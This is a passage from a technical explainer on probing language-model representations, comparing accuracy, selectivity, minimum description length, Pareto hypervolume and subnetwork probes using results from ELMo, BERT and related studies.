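| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

(The published compression values imply that a kilobit here is 1,024 bits. On that reading, the real tags at layer 1 cost 0.09 bits per token, against 5.49 for the uniform code.)

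Accuracy and description length rank the tasks differently at layer 0. The probe is 2.6 points more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags need 64% more bits with the variational code and 75% more with the online code. Voita and Titov describe the codes for the random tags as at least twice as long as those for the real tags, which is true at layers 1 and 2 but not at layer 0.

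They also call accuracy wrong at layer 0 and description length correct, but which measure is correct depends on the question. A layer-0 vector identifies the word, and the word fully determines the control tag but not the real one. If the question is which labels the vectors determine, the higher control accuracy is therefore correct. Description length measures how simple the relation between vectors and labels is. That relation is not simple for the control tags, because they are random and a probe has to learn them word by word.

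The control codes get longer with each layer, from 267 to 612 kilobits, as individual words become harder to recognise. The codes for the real tags are shortest at layer 1, which also has the highest accuracy. Description length therefore ranks ELMo's contextual layers in the same order as accuracy, whereas selectivity reverses that order.

The pruned probes show the difference between the tasks. Each probe started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table lists how many inputs and how many units in each hidden layer remained after training, and how many weights a network of that size has.

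| Layer | Task | Inputs and units left | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Real | 406, 33, 49 | 17,000 |
| 0 | Control | 427, 214, 137 | 127,000 |
| 1 | Real | 664, 55, 35 | 40,000 |
| 1 | Control | 824, 272, 260 | 307,000 |
| 2 | Real | 750, 75, 41 | 61,000 |
| 2 | Control | 815, 308, 481 | 421,000 |

At every layer, the probe trained on the control task kept about seven times as many weights as the probe trained on the real tags. Without any search, training on the real tags produced hidden layers close to the size that Hewitt and Liang had apparently picked by hand.

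The number of weights is only a rough guide to the codelength. The probe for real tags at layer 0 is the smallest, yet its code is nearly twice as long as the one at layer 1, because layer 0 lacks the context and many labels take many bits to encode however good the probe is. Each weight also takes far fewer than 32 bits to encode. At layer 1 the whole code, including the labels, comes to about two bits per surviving weight.

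### Ten probe designs and five random seeds

An accuracy comparison can depend on arbitrary choices about the probe. To see whether codelength has the same problem, Voita and Titov repeated the experiment using probes with one or two hidden layers and five hidden-layer sizes. At layer 0, the real tags gave almost the same results in all ten cases, with accuracies of 93.5% to 93.7% and variational codelengths of 159 to 163 kilobits. The table shows the control task results, with accuracy followed by variational codelength in kilobits.

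| Hidden units per layer | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96.8 / 254 | 96.3 / 267 |
| 500 | 97.2 / 257 | 96.2 / 268 |
| 250 | 96.6 / 257 | 96.1 / 274 |
| 100 | 95.3 / 269 | 95.5 / 261 |
| 50 | 92.7 / 336 | 93.1 / 314 |

Accuracy is higher on the control task than on the real one in eight of the ten probe designs, and lower only with the two smallest probes. The control task has the longer code in all ten designs, and its online code is also longer in every one.

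The ordering and the codelength of the real tags are stable here, but the control codelengths vary a good deal. With one hidden layer, the online code for the control tags at layer 0 grows from 275 kilobits with 1,000 units to 438 with 50. The ratio of control to real codelength rises from 1.7 to 2.7 as the probe shrinks, so it depends on the probe just as selectivity does.

Description length also does little to show which of the ten designs is best. On the real tags at layer 1, the variational codelengths range only from 82 to 85 kilobits, presumably because training prunes the unneeded parts of the large probes. The online codelengths range slightly more widely, from 87 to 96 kilobits, and produce a modest rank reversal. The probe with two hidden layers of 500 units had the highest accuracy, 97.8%, with a code of 93 kilobits. The probe with one hidden layer of 250 units was 0.3 points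 less accurate, but its code was 6 kilobits shorter.

Voita and Titov then trained their main probe with five random seeds. The accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 changed with the seed: layer 1 was 0.17 points more accurate with one seed and 0.10 points less accurate with another. The codelengths of the two layers stayed well apart for all five seeds. One likely reason is that codelength draws on more data. Accuracy counts the errors on 56,684 test tokens, so a gap of 0.1 points is 57 tokens, while the online code adds up the bits needed to encode 950,028 training labels and also reflects the probability the probe assigned to each. As Voita and Titov point out, nobody knows the true ranking of these two layers, so the result shows that codelength is repeatable but not that it ranks the layers correctly.

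### Trained and untrained networks

Probes had also been surprisingly accurate on the other baseline, an untrained network. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained input layer and replaced all the weights above it with random orthonormal matrices, which mix their inputs without losing information. They probed this version and the fully trained ELMo on seven tasks, three of which appear below. In part-of-speech tagging, the probe labels a single word. For constituents, it labels a span by phrase type, so "something bigger or deeper" should be labeled a noun phrase. For semantic roles, it is given a verb and another phrase, and labels the part that phrase plays in the action, such as the agent.

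Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, then the variational and online codelengths in kilobits. The tagging figures come from a different, larger dataset than the figures above, so their codelengths are not comparable.

| Task | Layer 0 | Trained, layer 1 | Trained, layer 2 | Untrained, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 / 483 / 462 | 97.8 / 209 / 192 | 97.5 / 252 / 216 | 95.7 / 273 / 294 |
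| Constituents | 75.9 / 1,181 / 1,149 | 86.4 / 603 / 570 | 85.1 / 719 / 680 | 77.6 / 877 / 1,081 |
| Semantic roles | 81.1 / 411 / 381 | 91.9 / 228 / 212 | 90.2 / 272 / 245 | 84.4 / 306 / 365 |

On all three tasks, the trained network has both the higher accuracy and the shorter code, so no ranking reverses. (On coreference, one of the other four tasks, the two codes disagree about whether layer 2 of the trained network beats the untrained one.)

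Voita and Titov argue that description length shows a large difference between trained and untrained networks where accuracy shows a small one, but they compare a difference in percentage points with differences in per cent. For part of speech, the untrained network's accuracy is 2.1 points lower, while the code is 31% longer with the variational method and 53% longer with the online one. The error rate, however, nearly doubles, from 2.2% to 4.3%, so in relative terms accuracy separates the networks more clearly than either code does. The same is true for semantic roles. For constituents, the error rate rises by 65%, more than the variational code (45%) but less than the online code (90%).

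Comparing each network with layer 0 is more informative, because it shows how much the network gains by mixing in context. Voita and Titov conclude that the untrained network gains less than half as much compression as the trained one. For part of speech, this is true with the online code, where the untrained network gets 41% of the trained network's gain, but not with the variational code, where it gets 59%. With the variational code, compression rises from 23.4 at layer 0 to 41.4 in the untrained network and 54.0 in the trained one. On the other two tasks, the conclusion holds with both codes, and most clearly with the online code, where the untrained network gets only about 5% of the gain. Random mixing evidently helps a probe tag single words much more than it helps with phrases and their roles.

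The untrained network's second layer gave almost the same codelengths as its first, with 273 kilobits for both on part of speech, and 877 and 875 on constituents. This is a useful check on the method, since another layer of random mixing shouldn't add or remove anything that matters to the probe. In the trained network, layer 2 needed more bits than layer 1 on all three tasks.

The pruned probes differ much less in size between the trained and untrained layers than between real and random tags. For part of speech, the probe kept 42 and 172 hidden units on the trained first layer, and 50 and 228 on the untrained one. For constituents, it kept 53 and 227 on the trained layer, and 57 and 235 on the untrained one. A small probe can therefore do most of what is possible with untrained vectors, and much of the extra codelength probably comes from labels the probe cannot predict well.

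### Gender and phonology

Two studies from 2025 used the online code to compare layers and training methods. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) probed BERT, RoBERTa and similar models with 396,347 short biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and occupation. They measured how much each layer's vectors compress the gender labels and compared this with the compression achieved by the same network with random weights.

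In all the models, compression fell over the early and middle layers to below that of the random network, then rose to its maximum in the final layer. The dip need not mean that the models suppress gender, although the authors propose that it does. Biographies normally contain words such as *she* and *his*, which remain easy to recognise in an untrained network.

They then tested methods meant to reduce gender bias. The most effective method was training BERT-large from the start on text with its gendered words changed, which lowered final-layer compression from 23.08 to 11.98. Applying the same method to an already trained model lowered it only to 20.34. In BERT-base, extra dropout after training raised compression slightly, from 23.47 to 24.63, even though the model improved on all three benchmarks of biased output. Training the models to predict occupations, with no attempt to remove bias,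 greatly reduced compression in the final layers.

(The paper's formula defines compression as codelength divided by the uniform code, but its values only make sense as the inverse.)

The compression ratios make the changes look larger than they are. With two labels, the uniform code uses 1 bit per person, so a compression of 23.08 means 0.043 bits per person and 11.98 means 0.083. The best method nearly doubled the codelength, but the vectors still saved 92% of the bits, down from 96%, so gender remained very easy to extract. The increase in compression for BERT-base shortened the code by only 0.002 bits per person, which is too small to interpret without repeated runs. For scores this high, codelength per label or space saving gives a better sense of how much information a method has removed.

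Astrach and Pinter (2025), in *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models*, tested whether models that learn to inflect words also learn the properties of speech sounds. They trained small transformers on phonetic transcriptions in seven languages, then probed the vectors for features such as whether a sound is voiced or long. Features involved in local changes compressed well in the vectors of single sounds. These included voicing in Turkish, where the final consonant of *kebap* becomes voiced in *kebabi*, and length in Hungarian, where consonants lengthen before some endings. Hungarian length had the highest compression of any feature in the inflection models.

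The result was different for vowel harmony, which in Turkish and Hungarian requires vowels throughout a word to agree in features such as lip rounding. Rounding did not stand out in the vectors of single sounds, but harmony compressed well in the output of the transformer's encoder, which combines information from all the sounds. Measured by the same score, local and long-distance patterns thus appeared in different parts of the network.

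Models that only copied words, without inflecting them, had equal or higher compression in the vectors of single sounds. This complicates the idea that the models learn these features because inflection requires them. Astrach and Pinter suggest noise in the data as a reason. Copying words may also be enough to learn which sounds behave alike.

As a control task, they shuffled the features at random. Compression stayed below 1, meaning that the probe did worse than the uniform code, and they take this as confirmation that compression is a good indicator. But if they shuffled the labels example by example, Blier and Ollivier's counting argument guarantees almost exactly this outcome, even for a probe that memorises. The probe could well have memorised, because the researchers included each vector three times to enlarge a small dataset. If copies of a vector fell into different blocks, the probe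 could learn the label from one copy and then encode the labels of the others with almost no extra bits.

Researchers can also use description length to track a network during training. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models of five sizes with ten random seeds each and probed them for seven linguistic properties, including parts of speech and named entities. They used the variational code and divided each codelength by that of the same model before training, so a lower ratio is better. The ratio began to fall after about 1,000 training steps and levelled off by about 10,000. Models with more than 100 million parameters ended 5 to 10 percentage points lower than smaller ones on properties related to meaning, but about the same on grammatical ones. The probes' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, followed the same course over training but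 improved with model size even on the grammatical properties, where codelength differed little.

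## When selectivity, description length and other complexity scores disagree

For part-of-speech tagging with a linear probe, selectivity is higher on ELMo's second layer (31.4) than on its first (26.0). Description length reverses this ranking, since Voita and Titov needed 85 kilobits to transmit the tags with layer 1 and 103 with layer 2. They used an MLP rather than a linear probe, but this doesn't explain the conflict, because the same MLP was also more selective on layer 2 (7.9 points) than on layer 1 (5.6).

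### Subtracting a control in bits

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. Codelength involves no such subtraction, but Voita and Titov also measured it for the control tags, so we can calculate the equivalent difference in bits. The table gives their results in kilobits for the MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Ranked first |
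|---|---|---|---|
| Real tags, variational code | 85 | 103 | Layer 1 |
| Control tags, variational code | 470 | 612 | |
| Control minus real, variational code | 385 | 509 | Layer 2 |
| Real tags, online code | 96 | 115 | Layer 1 |
| Control tags, online code | 515 | 717 | |
| Control minus real, online code | 419 | 602 | Layer 2 |

The gap between the control and real codelengths favours layer 2, as selectivity does. This holds with both codes for all ten probe designs that Voita and Titov tried, and dividing the codelengths instead of subtracting them gives the same order. The conflict therefore comes from comparing with a control rather than from measuring in bits.

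With the variational code, moving from layer 1 to layer 2 adds 18 kilobits to the codelength of the real tags and 142 to that of the random control tags. The gap is wider at layer 2 only because the control tags are so much harder to learn from that layer. The gap is useful for checking that the real tags are far easier to learn from a single layer than the control tags, and they are for both of ELMo's contextual layers. The codelength of the real tags more directly measures how easily parts of speech can be read from each layer, and it is shorter for layer 1.

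However, codelength does not remove the influence of word identity. Some of layer 1's advantage may come from words being easier to recognise there, and the two layers scored almost the same under conditional probing. Researchers could combine the two methods by joining ELMo's input vectors to each layer's vectors before computing the codelength.

### When the two codes disagree

Voita and Titov report that their two codes agree. This holds for most comparisons, but three from their seven tasks are exceptions. The tasks involved are labeling named entities (such as places), labeling the relation between two phrases (such as an instrument and the person using it), and coreference, which means deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The codelengths below are in kilobits.

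| Comparison | Accuracy, standard probe (%) | Accuracy, variational probe (%) | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities, layer 1 / layer 2 | 95.0 / 95.3 | 95.0 / 94.9 | 27 / 30 | 27 / 26 |
| Relations, layer 1 / layer 2 | 75.2 / 77.0 | 71.1 / 71.6 | 8.0 / 8.4 | 8.8 / 8.6 |
| Coreference at layer 2, trained / untrained | 92.2 / 90.4 | 90.3 / 90.5 | 56.8 / 54.3 | 55 / 65 |

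On entities and relations, the variational code ranks layer 1 first and the online code ranks layer 2 first, although Voita and Titov write that layer 2 is worse on every task. The online gaps are tiny. For entities, the published compression values are 19.8 and 19.9. For relations, the gap is 0.2 kilobits, and with only 6,851 training examples, it could easily depend on their order or on the random seed.

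The coreference result is more surprising, because the variational code ranks a trained layer below an untrained one. The variational probe was 1.9 points less accurate than the standard probe on the trained vectors, but about equally accurate on the untrained ones. The variational method seems to have found a poor probe for the trained layer, which made the code longer. In the other two tasks, switching to the variational probe similarly reduced accuracy more on layer 2, the layer that the variational code ranked lower.

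Both codes give upper bounds on description length, so the shorter one is always the better estimate, whichever code it comes from. For coreference, the shorter code is the online code for the trained layer (55) and the variational code for the untrained layer (54.3). By these estimates, the two layers have about the same description length, and neither code shows that the trained layer makes coreference easier to describe.

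### How many labels the code covers

The ranking can also depend on how many labels Alice sends. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, illustrate this with a parity problem. Suppose that every input is a string of 20 random bits. Someone has secretly chosen some of the 20 positions, and the label is 1 if the bits there contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. There are two representations to compare:

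- The noisy label is a single bit that equals the correct label 90% of the time.
- The raw input is the full string of 20 bits.

With the noisy label, a probe can copy the bit and be right 90% of the time from the start, but it can never do better. If it also assigns the right probabilities, encoding each label takes 0.469 bits, the entropy of a 90:10 split.

With the raw input, each labelled example is a linear equation about which positions are in the secret set. The probe can only guess the label of an example whose equation is independent of the earlier ones, and that costs 1 bit. It can work out all other labels exactly, at no cost. Twenty independent equations reveal the secret, so the total code never exceeds 20 bits. (This assumes a probe that solves the equations. Ordinary neural probes find parity much harder to learn.)

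| Labelled examples | Noisy label: accuracy | Noisy label: total bits | Raw input: accuracy | Raw input: total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 4.7 | 50% | 10 |
| 30 | 90% | 14.1 | 100% | 20 |
| 43 | 90% | 20.2 | 100% | 20 |
| 100 | 90% | 46.9 | 100% | 20 |

The raw input overtakes the noisy label in accuracy soon after 20 examples, but its code becomes shorter only at 43. In between, accuracy and codelength rank the two differently. The codelength ranking changes later because the total still includes the early guesses.

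Whitney and colleagues explain such cases with a curve that plots the average loss on new examples against the number of training labels. The loss is cross-entropy, the codelength of one label. The validation loss is the height of the curve at *n* labels, and the online codelength is the area under it from 0 to *n*. With an expressive enough probe, the height of the curve as the number of labels goes to infinity corresponds to mutual information. If one representation has a lower loss with few labels but levels off early, it can keep the shorter codelength long after another representation reaches a lower loss.

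### Choosing a target loss

Dataset size is often an accident of how many labels someone could afford. Whitney and colleagues propose choosing a target loss ε instead and measuring how much it takes to reach it. Writing *L*(*i*) for the expected loss after training on *i* labels, they define two scores:

- Epsilon sample complexity is the smallest *n* for which *L*(*n*) ≤ ε.
- Surplus description length is Σᵢ max(0, *L*(*i*) − ε), summed over all *i*, which is the area between the curve and the line at height ε.

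In the parity problem, the raw input needs about 22 examples to reach a target of 0.2 bits and has a surplus of about 15 bits. The noisy label never reaches that target, so both of its scores are infinite. A target of 0.5 bits reverses the ranking. The noisy label meets it immediately with no surplus, while the raw input needs 20 examples and has a surplus of about 9 bits. The new scores don't depend on dataset size, but their ranking can still change with the target, ε. This is an improvement mainly because researchers have to state and defend their choice of ε.

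If an application requires a certain performance, that can set the target loss ε. Otherwise, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw inputs and using its validation loss as ε, which ensures that the target is achievable. A target below the lowest possible loss would make both scores infinite for every representation.

They tested the scores on MNIST's handwritten digits with three representations: the raw pixels, features from a network trained on CIFAR-10 pictures, and eight numbers from an autoencoder trained to reproduce digits. The table gives the results for ε = 0.1. Losses, codelengths and surpluses are in nats, natural-logarithm units of about 1.44 bits each.

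| Labels | Score | CIFAR features | Pixels | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Validation loss | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| 60 | Codelength | 123 | 147 | 94 |
| 31,936 | Validation loss | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 31,936 | Codelength | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| 31,936 | Surplus description length | 261 | 1,837 | over 1,705 |
| 31,936 | Epsilon sample complexity | 3,395 | 31,936 | over 31,936 |

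With 60 labels, the autoencoder has the lowest loss and the shortest code, but no representation is close to the target. With 31,936 labels, the CIFAR features are best on every score. The pixels have a lower loss than the autoencoder but a slightly longer code, as in the middle of the parity example. If the losses stayed the same, the pixels would have the shorter code after a few thousand more labels.

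"Over 1,705" means the autoencoder had not reached the target, so its surplus was still growing. Both scores are useful in this respect, because they give a lower bound instead of a ranking when an experiment has too little data. The autoencoder's 1,705 is therefore not a better score than the pixels' 1,837.

Whitney and colleagues also compared ELMo's layers on part-of-speech tagging. With 461 labels, layer 0 had the shortest code, 885 nats compared with 1,009 for layer 1 and 1,018 for layer 2, although layer 1 had a slightly lower validation loss than layer 0 (0.74 compared with 0.75). With 474,838 labels, layer 1 had the shortest code, 52,649 nats compared with 65,469 for layer 2 and 92,403 for layer 0. A researcher with only a few hundred labels could therefore conclude from codelength that ELMo's context layers add nothing for tagging.

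At the larger size, layer 1 reached the target loss of 0.1 with about half as many labels as layer 2. The published surpluses, 2,765 nats for layer 1 and 7,070 for layer 2, give the same order but are too low to be consistent with the codelengths. The surplus cannot be less than the codelength minus *n*ε, which is about 5,165 nats for layer 1 and 17,985 for layer 2. These minimums also give the same order, but the individual surpluses are unreliable, probably because the researchers estimated surplus and codelength from different sets of dataset sizes.

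### Subtracting the loss that the model reaches

The best possible loss would be a natural target, but it is usually unknown. The January 2026 paper *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* replaces it with the loss that the trained model actually reaches on test data:

excess description length = online codelength − *n* × test loss

Researchers can compute excess description length from one training run and a test set, without choosing a target or waiting for the curve to level off. The paper proves that its expected value is never negative if training never raises the expected loss on new data. Overfitting can break this condition. For example, a probe that memorises random labels may predict new ones confidently but do worse than a coin toss, which can make its excess description length negative.

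The paper says its score converges to surplus description length as the data grows, but proves this only for the average per example. For instance, if the test loss exceeded the best possible loss by 5/*n* bits, the two totals would stay 5 bits apart however large *n* became.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) instead subtracts the final loss on the training labels, so memorised labels add to its score. Voita and Titov used the same subtraction to estimate the description length of the probe itself.

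Excess description length cannot rank representations by itself. After 30 examples of the parity problem, it is 20 bits for the raw input and 0 for the noisy label, because the probe had nothing more to learn from the noisy label. But it would also be 0 for a representation that contained no information about the label. A low value can mean the property was easy to read from the start or the probe never learned to read it, and only the test loss distinguishes these cases.

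The paper is about whether training on new data teaches a language model a capability or brings out one it already had. This resembles the question of what a probe learned and what the representation already encoded, except that the training changes the whole model, or a small set of added weights, instead of a probe. *Bits That Count*, the empirical companion, reports that bringing out an existing capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example are enough to bring out an existing capability.

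These amounts depend on the training method, since a different learning rate changes both the codelength and the final loss. The January paper also cautions that excess description length measures improved prediction, not understanding. A model may improve by exploiting a statistical shortcut, so this score needs the same controls for shortcuts as any other.

### What counts as a simple probe

Codelength combines accuracy and complexity in one number. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue for reporting them separately. They train many probes on each representation and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and these probes form a curve called the frontier. The frontiers of two representations may cross, so that one representation is better for simple probes and the other for complex ones.

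They tried several measures of complexity:

- The rank of a linear probe's weight matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values, or roughly how many separate directions in the representation the probe uses.
- The nuclear norm is the sum of those singular values, so it also depends on how large the weights are.
- Label-shuffled complexity is how accurately a probe of the same design can fit shuffled labels on its own training set.

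The last measure counts how many training labels the probe memorised and does not test the probe on new text, so unlike a control task, it can use labels shuffled token by token.

These measures can rank probes differently by simplicity. A matrix with singular values 10, 0.1 and 0.1 has rank 3 and a nuclear norm of 10.2. One with singular values 10, 10 and 0 has a lower rank, 2, but a higher nuclear norm, 20. Rank limits what a probe can compute, the nuclear norm describes its trained weights, and label-shuffled complexity also depends on how well training worked.

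Pimentel and colleagues summarise a frontier by its Pareto hypervolume, the area under it up to a maximum complexity. The choice of maximum can change which representation ranks higher. Suppose that probes on representation A reach 80% accuracy at any complexity, and probes on B reach 60% up to a complexity of 0.5 and 95% above it. With a maximum of 1, the average height of the frontier is 80% for A and 77.5% for B. With a maximum of 2, it is still 80% for A but 86.25% for B. Pimentel and colleagues advise against reporting the hypervolume without the curves.

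### Simple vectors that beat BERT

The experiments compared BERT with two kinds of vectors that are the same wherever a word occurs. One-hot vectors contain only the word's identity. FastText vectors are trained separately and partly reflect the word's spelling.

One-hot vectors gave the highest part-of-speech accuracy in all five languages tested when probes were limited to a very small nuclear norm. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, the non-contextual vectors gave higher accuracy than BERT's at every nuclear norm. Pimentel and colleagues call it nonsensical to conclude that one-hot vectors encode more linguistic structure than BERT. They attribute the result to the task, since looking up each word's most common tag was already 83% to 87% accurate in Basque, Finnish, Turkish and English, and 72% accurate in Marathi.

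This result is a problem for a common interpretation of complexity scores. Barez and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that a property counts as "more encoded" if a simpler probe can extract it. By that standard, one-hot vectors would encode parts of speech better than BERT does when the nuclear norm is the measure of complexity. The survey also recommends comparing against simple baselines such as random representations, which is more important here because a simple probe's success is informative about BERT only to the extent that it exceeds what the probe could achieve from the word alone.

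The set-up may also partly explain the one-hot result. Pimentel and colleagues kept the other vectors fixed but trained the one-hot vectors along with the probe, which in effect gave the probe an extra layer. The nuclear norm as they define it covers only the probe's final weight matrix. Training could therefore store each word's usual tag in the word's vector, where it wouldn't add to the measured complexity, and a simple final matrix would be enough. The norm also depends on the scale of the vectors, because multiplying them by ten lets a probe use weights a tenth the size.

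The next table shows how much the ranking depends on the measure. Each cell gives the hypervolume for part-of-speech tagging, first with BERT and then with fastText.

| Language | Nuclear norm | Rank | Label-shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.70 |
| English | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.75 |
| Finnish | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Marathi | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.50 / 0.57 |
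| Turkish | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.69 |

BERT leads on all three measures in English, and fastText leads on all three in Turkish. In Basque and Finnish, fastText leads on the nuclear norm and BERT leads on rank. In Marathi, BERT leads on the nuclear norm and rank but trails on label-shuffled complexity. Many of the gaps are only 0.01 or 0.02, so part-of-speech tagging seems to barely distinguish these two representations.

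### A harder task

Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend harder tasks. They tried full dependency parsing, in which a probe finds the parent of every word in the sentence. They adapted a standard parser by removing its LSTM, which would have let the probe process context itself. The table gives the hypervolume computed with label-shuffled complexity.

| Representation | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
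|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| fastText | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| One-hot | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Random vector for each word type | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

BERT's lead over fastText in English grows from 0.04 on tagging to 0.17 on parsing. In Turkish, BERT goes from slightly behind to slightly ahead. Marathi is the exception, with fastText still ahead by 0.02.

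Some of BERT's lead may come from word order, which the parser can get only from the vectors. If *the* occurs twice in a sentence, both occurrences have the same fastText vector, so the parser must predict the same parent for both. BERT gives the two occurrences different vectors. Adding each word's position to its fastText vector would show how much of the lead depends on word order.

The choice of complexity measure still matters on the harder task. When Pimentel and colleagues used the nuclear norm for parsing, one-hot vectors again did best with the simplest probes.

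### Probing with the network's own weights

Accuracy and low complexity need not conflict. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) search for a part of BERT that already performs the task, instead of adding hidden layers on top. They leave BERT's weights unchanged and learn a mask that sets some of them to zero, along with a simple classifier that turns the output into labels. During training, the mask values can lie between 0 and 1 so that gradient descent can adjust them, and a penalty pushes as many as possible to zero.

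They compared this subnetwork probe with an MLP probe on three versions of BERT: the trained model, a copy with random weights above the word embeddings, and a copy with random embeddings too. The scores below are percentages. They measure accuracy for tagging, the share of words with the correct parent and label for parsing, and F1 for named entities.

| Task | Probe | Trained BERT | Random above embeddings | Fully random |
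|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Subnetwork | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Tagging | MLP | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Parsing | Subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Parsing | MLP | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Named entities | Subnetwork | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Named entities | MLP | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

The subnetwork probe did better than the MLP probe on the trained BERT for all three tasks. Cao and colleagues also say that it did worse on random models, which would show that it is less able to learn a task by itself. That is true for named entities and for parsing with the fully random model, but on tagging it did better than the MLP on both random models. Its margin between trained and random models was still larger than the MLP's in every case, so it compares better overall even for tagging.

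Each probe's complexity was measured as the number of bits needed to transmit it. The subnetwork probe's mask takes one bit per entry, and a single entry can switch a whole group of weights on or off. Each weight in the MLP probe was counted as anywhere from 1 to 32 bits. The subnetwork probe was more accurate than the MLP at every complexity, even when each MLP weight was counted as 1 bit. With 72 bits, one for each weight matrix in BERT's layers, the subnetwork probe still did well on tagging and parsing, while the MLP's accuracy dropped sharply at around 20,000 bits.

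The 72 bits do not include the classifier on top, which both probes need. For 17 tags and BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, a linear classifier has about 13,000 weights. The small MLP is also at a disadvantage because Cao and colleagues shrank it by passing BERT's vector through fewer dimensions, which discards information before classification. A linear probe without a hidden layer would need no extra bits and would keep the whole vector. The comparison therefore shows that masking is a better use of a few bits than a narrow MLP, but reading parts of speech from BERT takes far more than 72 bits in total.

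Masking removes weights, so BERT produces vectors it would not normally compute. A successful subnetwork therefore shows that the trained weights contain a way of doing the task, not that a particular layer's usual output encodes the answer. It also shows where the useful weights are. Cao and colleagues found that in the trained BERT, the subnetworks for tagging were in lower layers than those for parsing, and those for named entities were higher still. In the model with random layers, the remaining weights were spread evenly. The method is still used, for example in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), which adopts the same kind of mask and penalty.

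## Whether the most accurate probe should be preferred after all

Selectivity and description length both penalize a probe that has to learn a lot from its training labels. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that this is a mistake and that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex. In their view, probing is meant to estimate how much information a representation contains about a property, and mutual information is the natural measure of that.

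### A better probe gives a tighter bound

The mutual information between a tag Z and a representation R is H(Z) − H(Z|R). Calculating H(Z|R) requires the true probabilities *p*(*z*|*r*), which nobody knows, but a probe supplies estimates *q*(*z*|*r*). Multiplying and dividing by *q* inside the logarithm gives

H(Z|R) = −E[log₂ *p*(Z|R)]

= −E[log₂ *q*(Z|R)] − E[log₂ (*p*(Z|R) / *q*(Z|R))]

= cross-entropy − KL

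where KL is the probe's error in bits. KL is never negative, so

I(Z;R) ≥ H(Z) − cross-entropy

The gap between the two sides is exactly the KL divergence. A better probe therefore raises the estimate towards the true value, and the estimate can exceed that value only through chance variation in the test data. Memorising training labels raises the estimate only if it improves predictions on new text.

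Hewitt and Liang asked whether high accuracy shows that a representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. A probe learns the task by bringing *q* closer to *p*, and *p* depends only on how the tags relate to the vectors.

The "best" probe in this argument is the one with the lowest cross-entropy, which may not be the most accurate. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives an example from vision-language models. A linear probe predicted which of four answers was correct, and for all five versions of the model its accuracy was more than 25 points higher than on random answers. But for three of the five, its cross-entropy was higher than H(Z), so the estimated bound on mutual information was zero. The probe had clearly found some information and was most likely too confident when it was wrong.

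### Why the vectors contain exactly what the sentence contains

The data-processing inequality states that applying a fixed function to data cannot add information:

I(Z;*f*(R)) ≤ I(Z;R)

BERT is a fixed function of the sentence S, so its vectors cannot contain more information about a tag than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues also assume that no two tokens in different contexts have the same vector. In that case BERT has an inverse, which recovers the sentence from the vectors, and applying the inequality twice gives

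I(Z;S) ≥ I(Z;BERT(S)) ≥ I(Z;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(Z;S)

The first and last terms are the same, so they are all equal, and the vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself. We know this before training any probe, and Pimentel and colleagues conclude that, on their definition, searching for syntax in the vectors is "nonsensical".

They support the assumption by arguing that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to share a vector. For decoder-only models, Nikolaou and colleagues later replaced this argument with a proof. But in those models a word's vector depends only on that word and the ones before it. In "love is blind", GPT-2 computes the vector for *love* before it processes *is*. The following words would help to show that *love* is a noun, but no probe on that vector can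 use them. The proof therefore shows that a single vector in such a model contains as much information as the text up to that point, not as much as the whole sentence.

The result also doesn't establish how hard the information is to recover. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm took an average of 28 seconds to reconstruct a 20-token prompt from GPT-2's vectors. An existing method for finding prompts took over 6,000 seconds and recovered none. Their algorithm runs candidate words through the network and needs the vectors at every position. The final vector alone also determines the prompt, but they left efficient recovery from that vector to future work.

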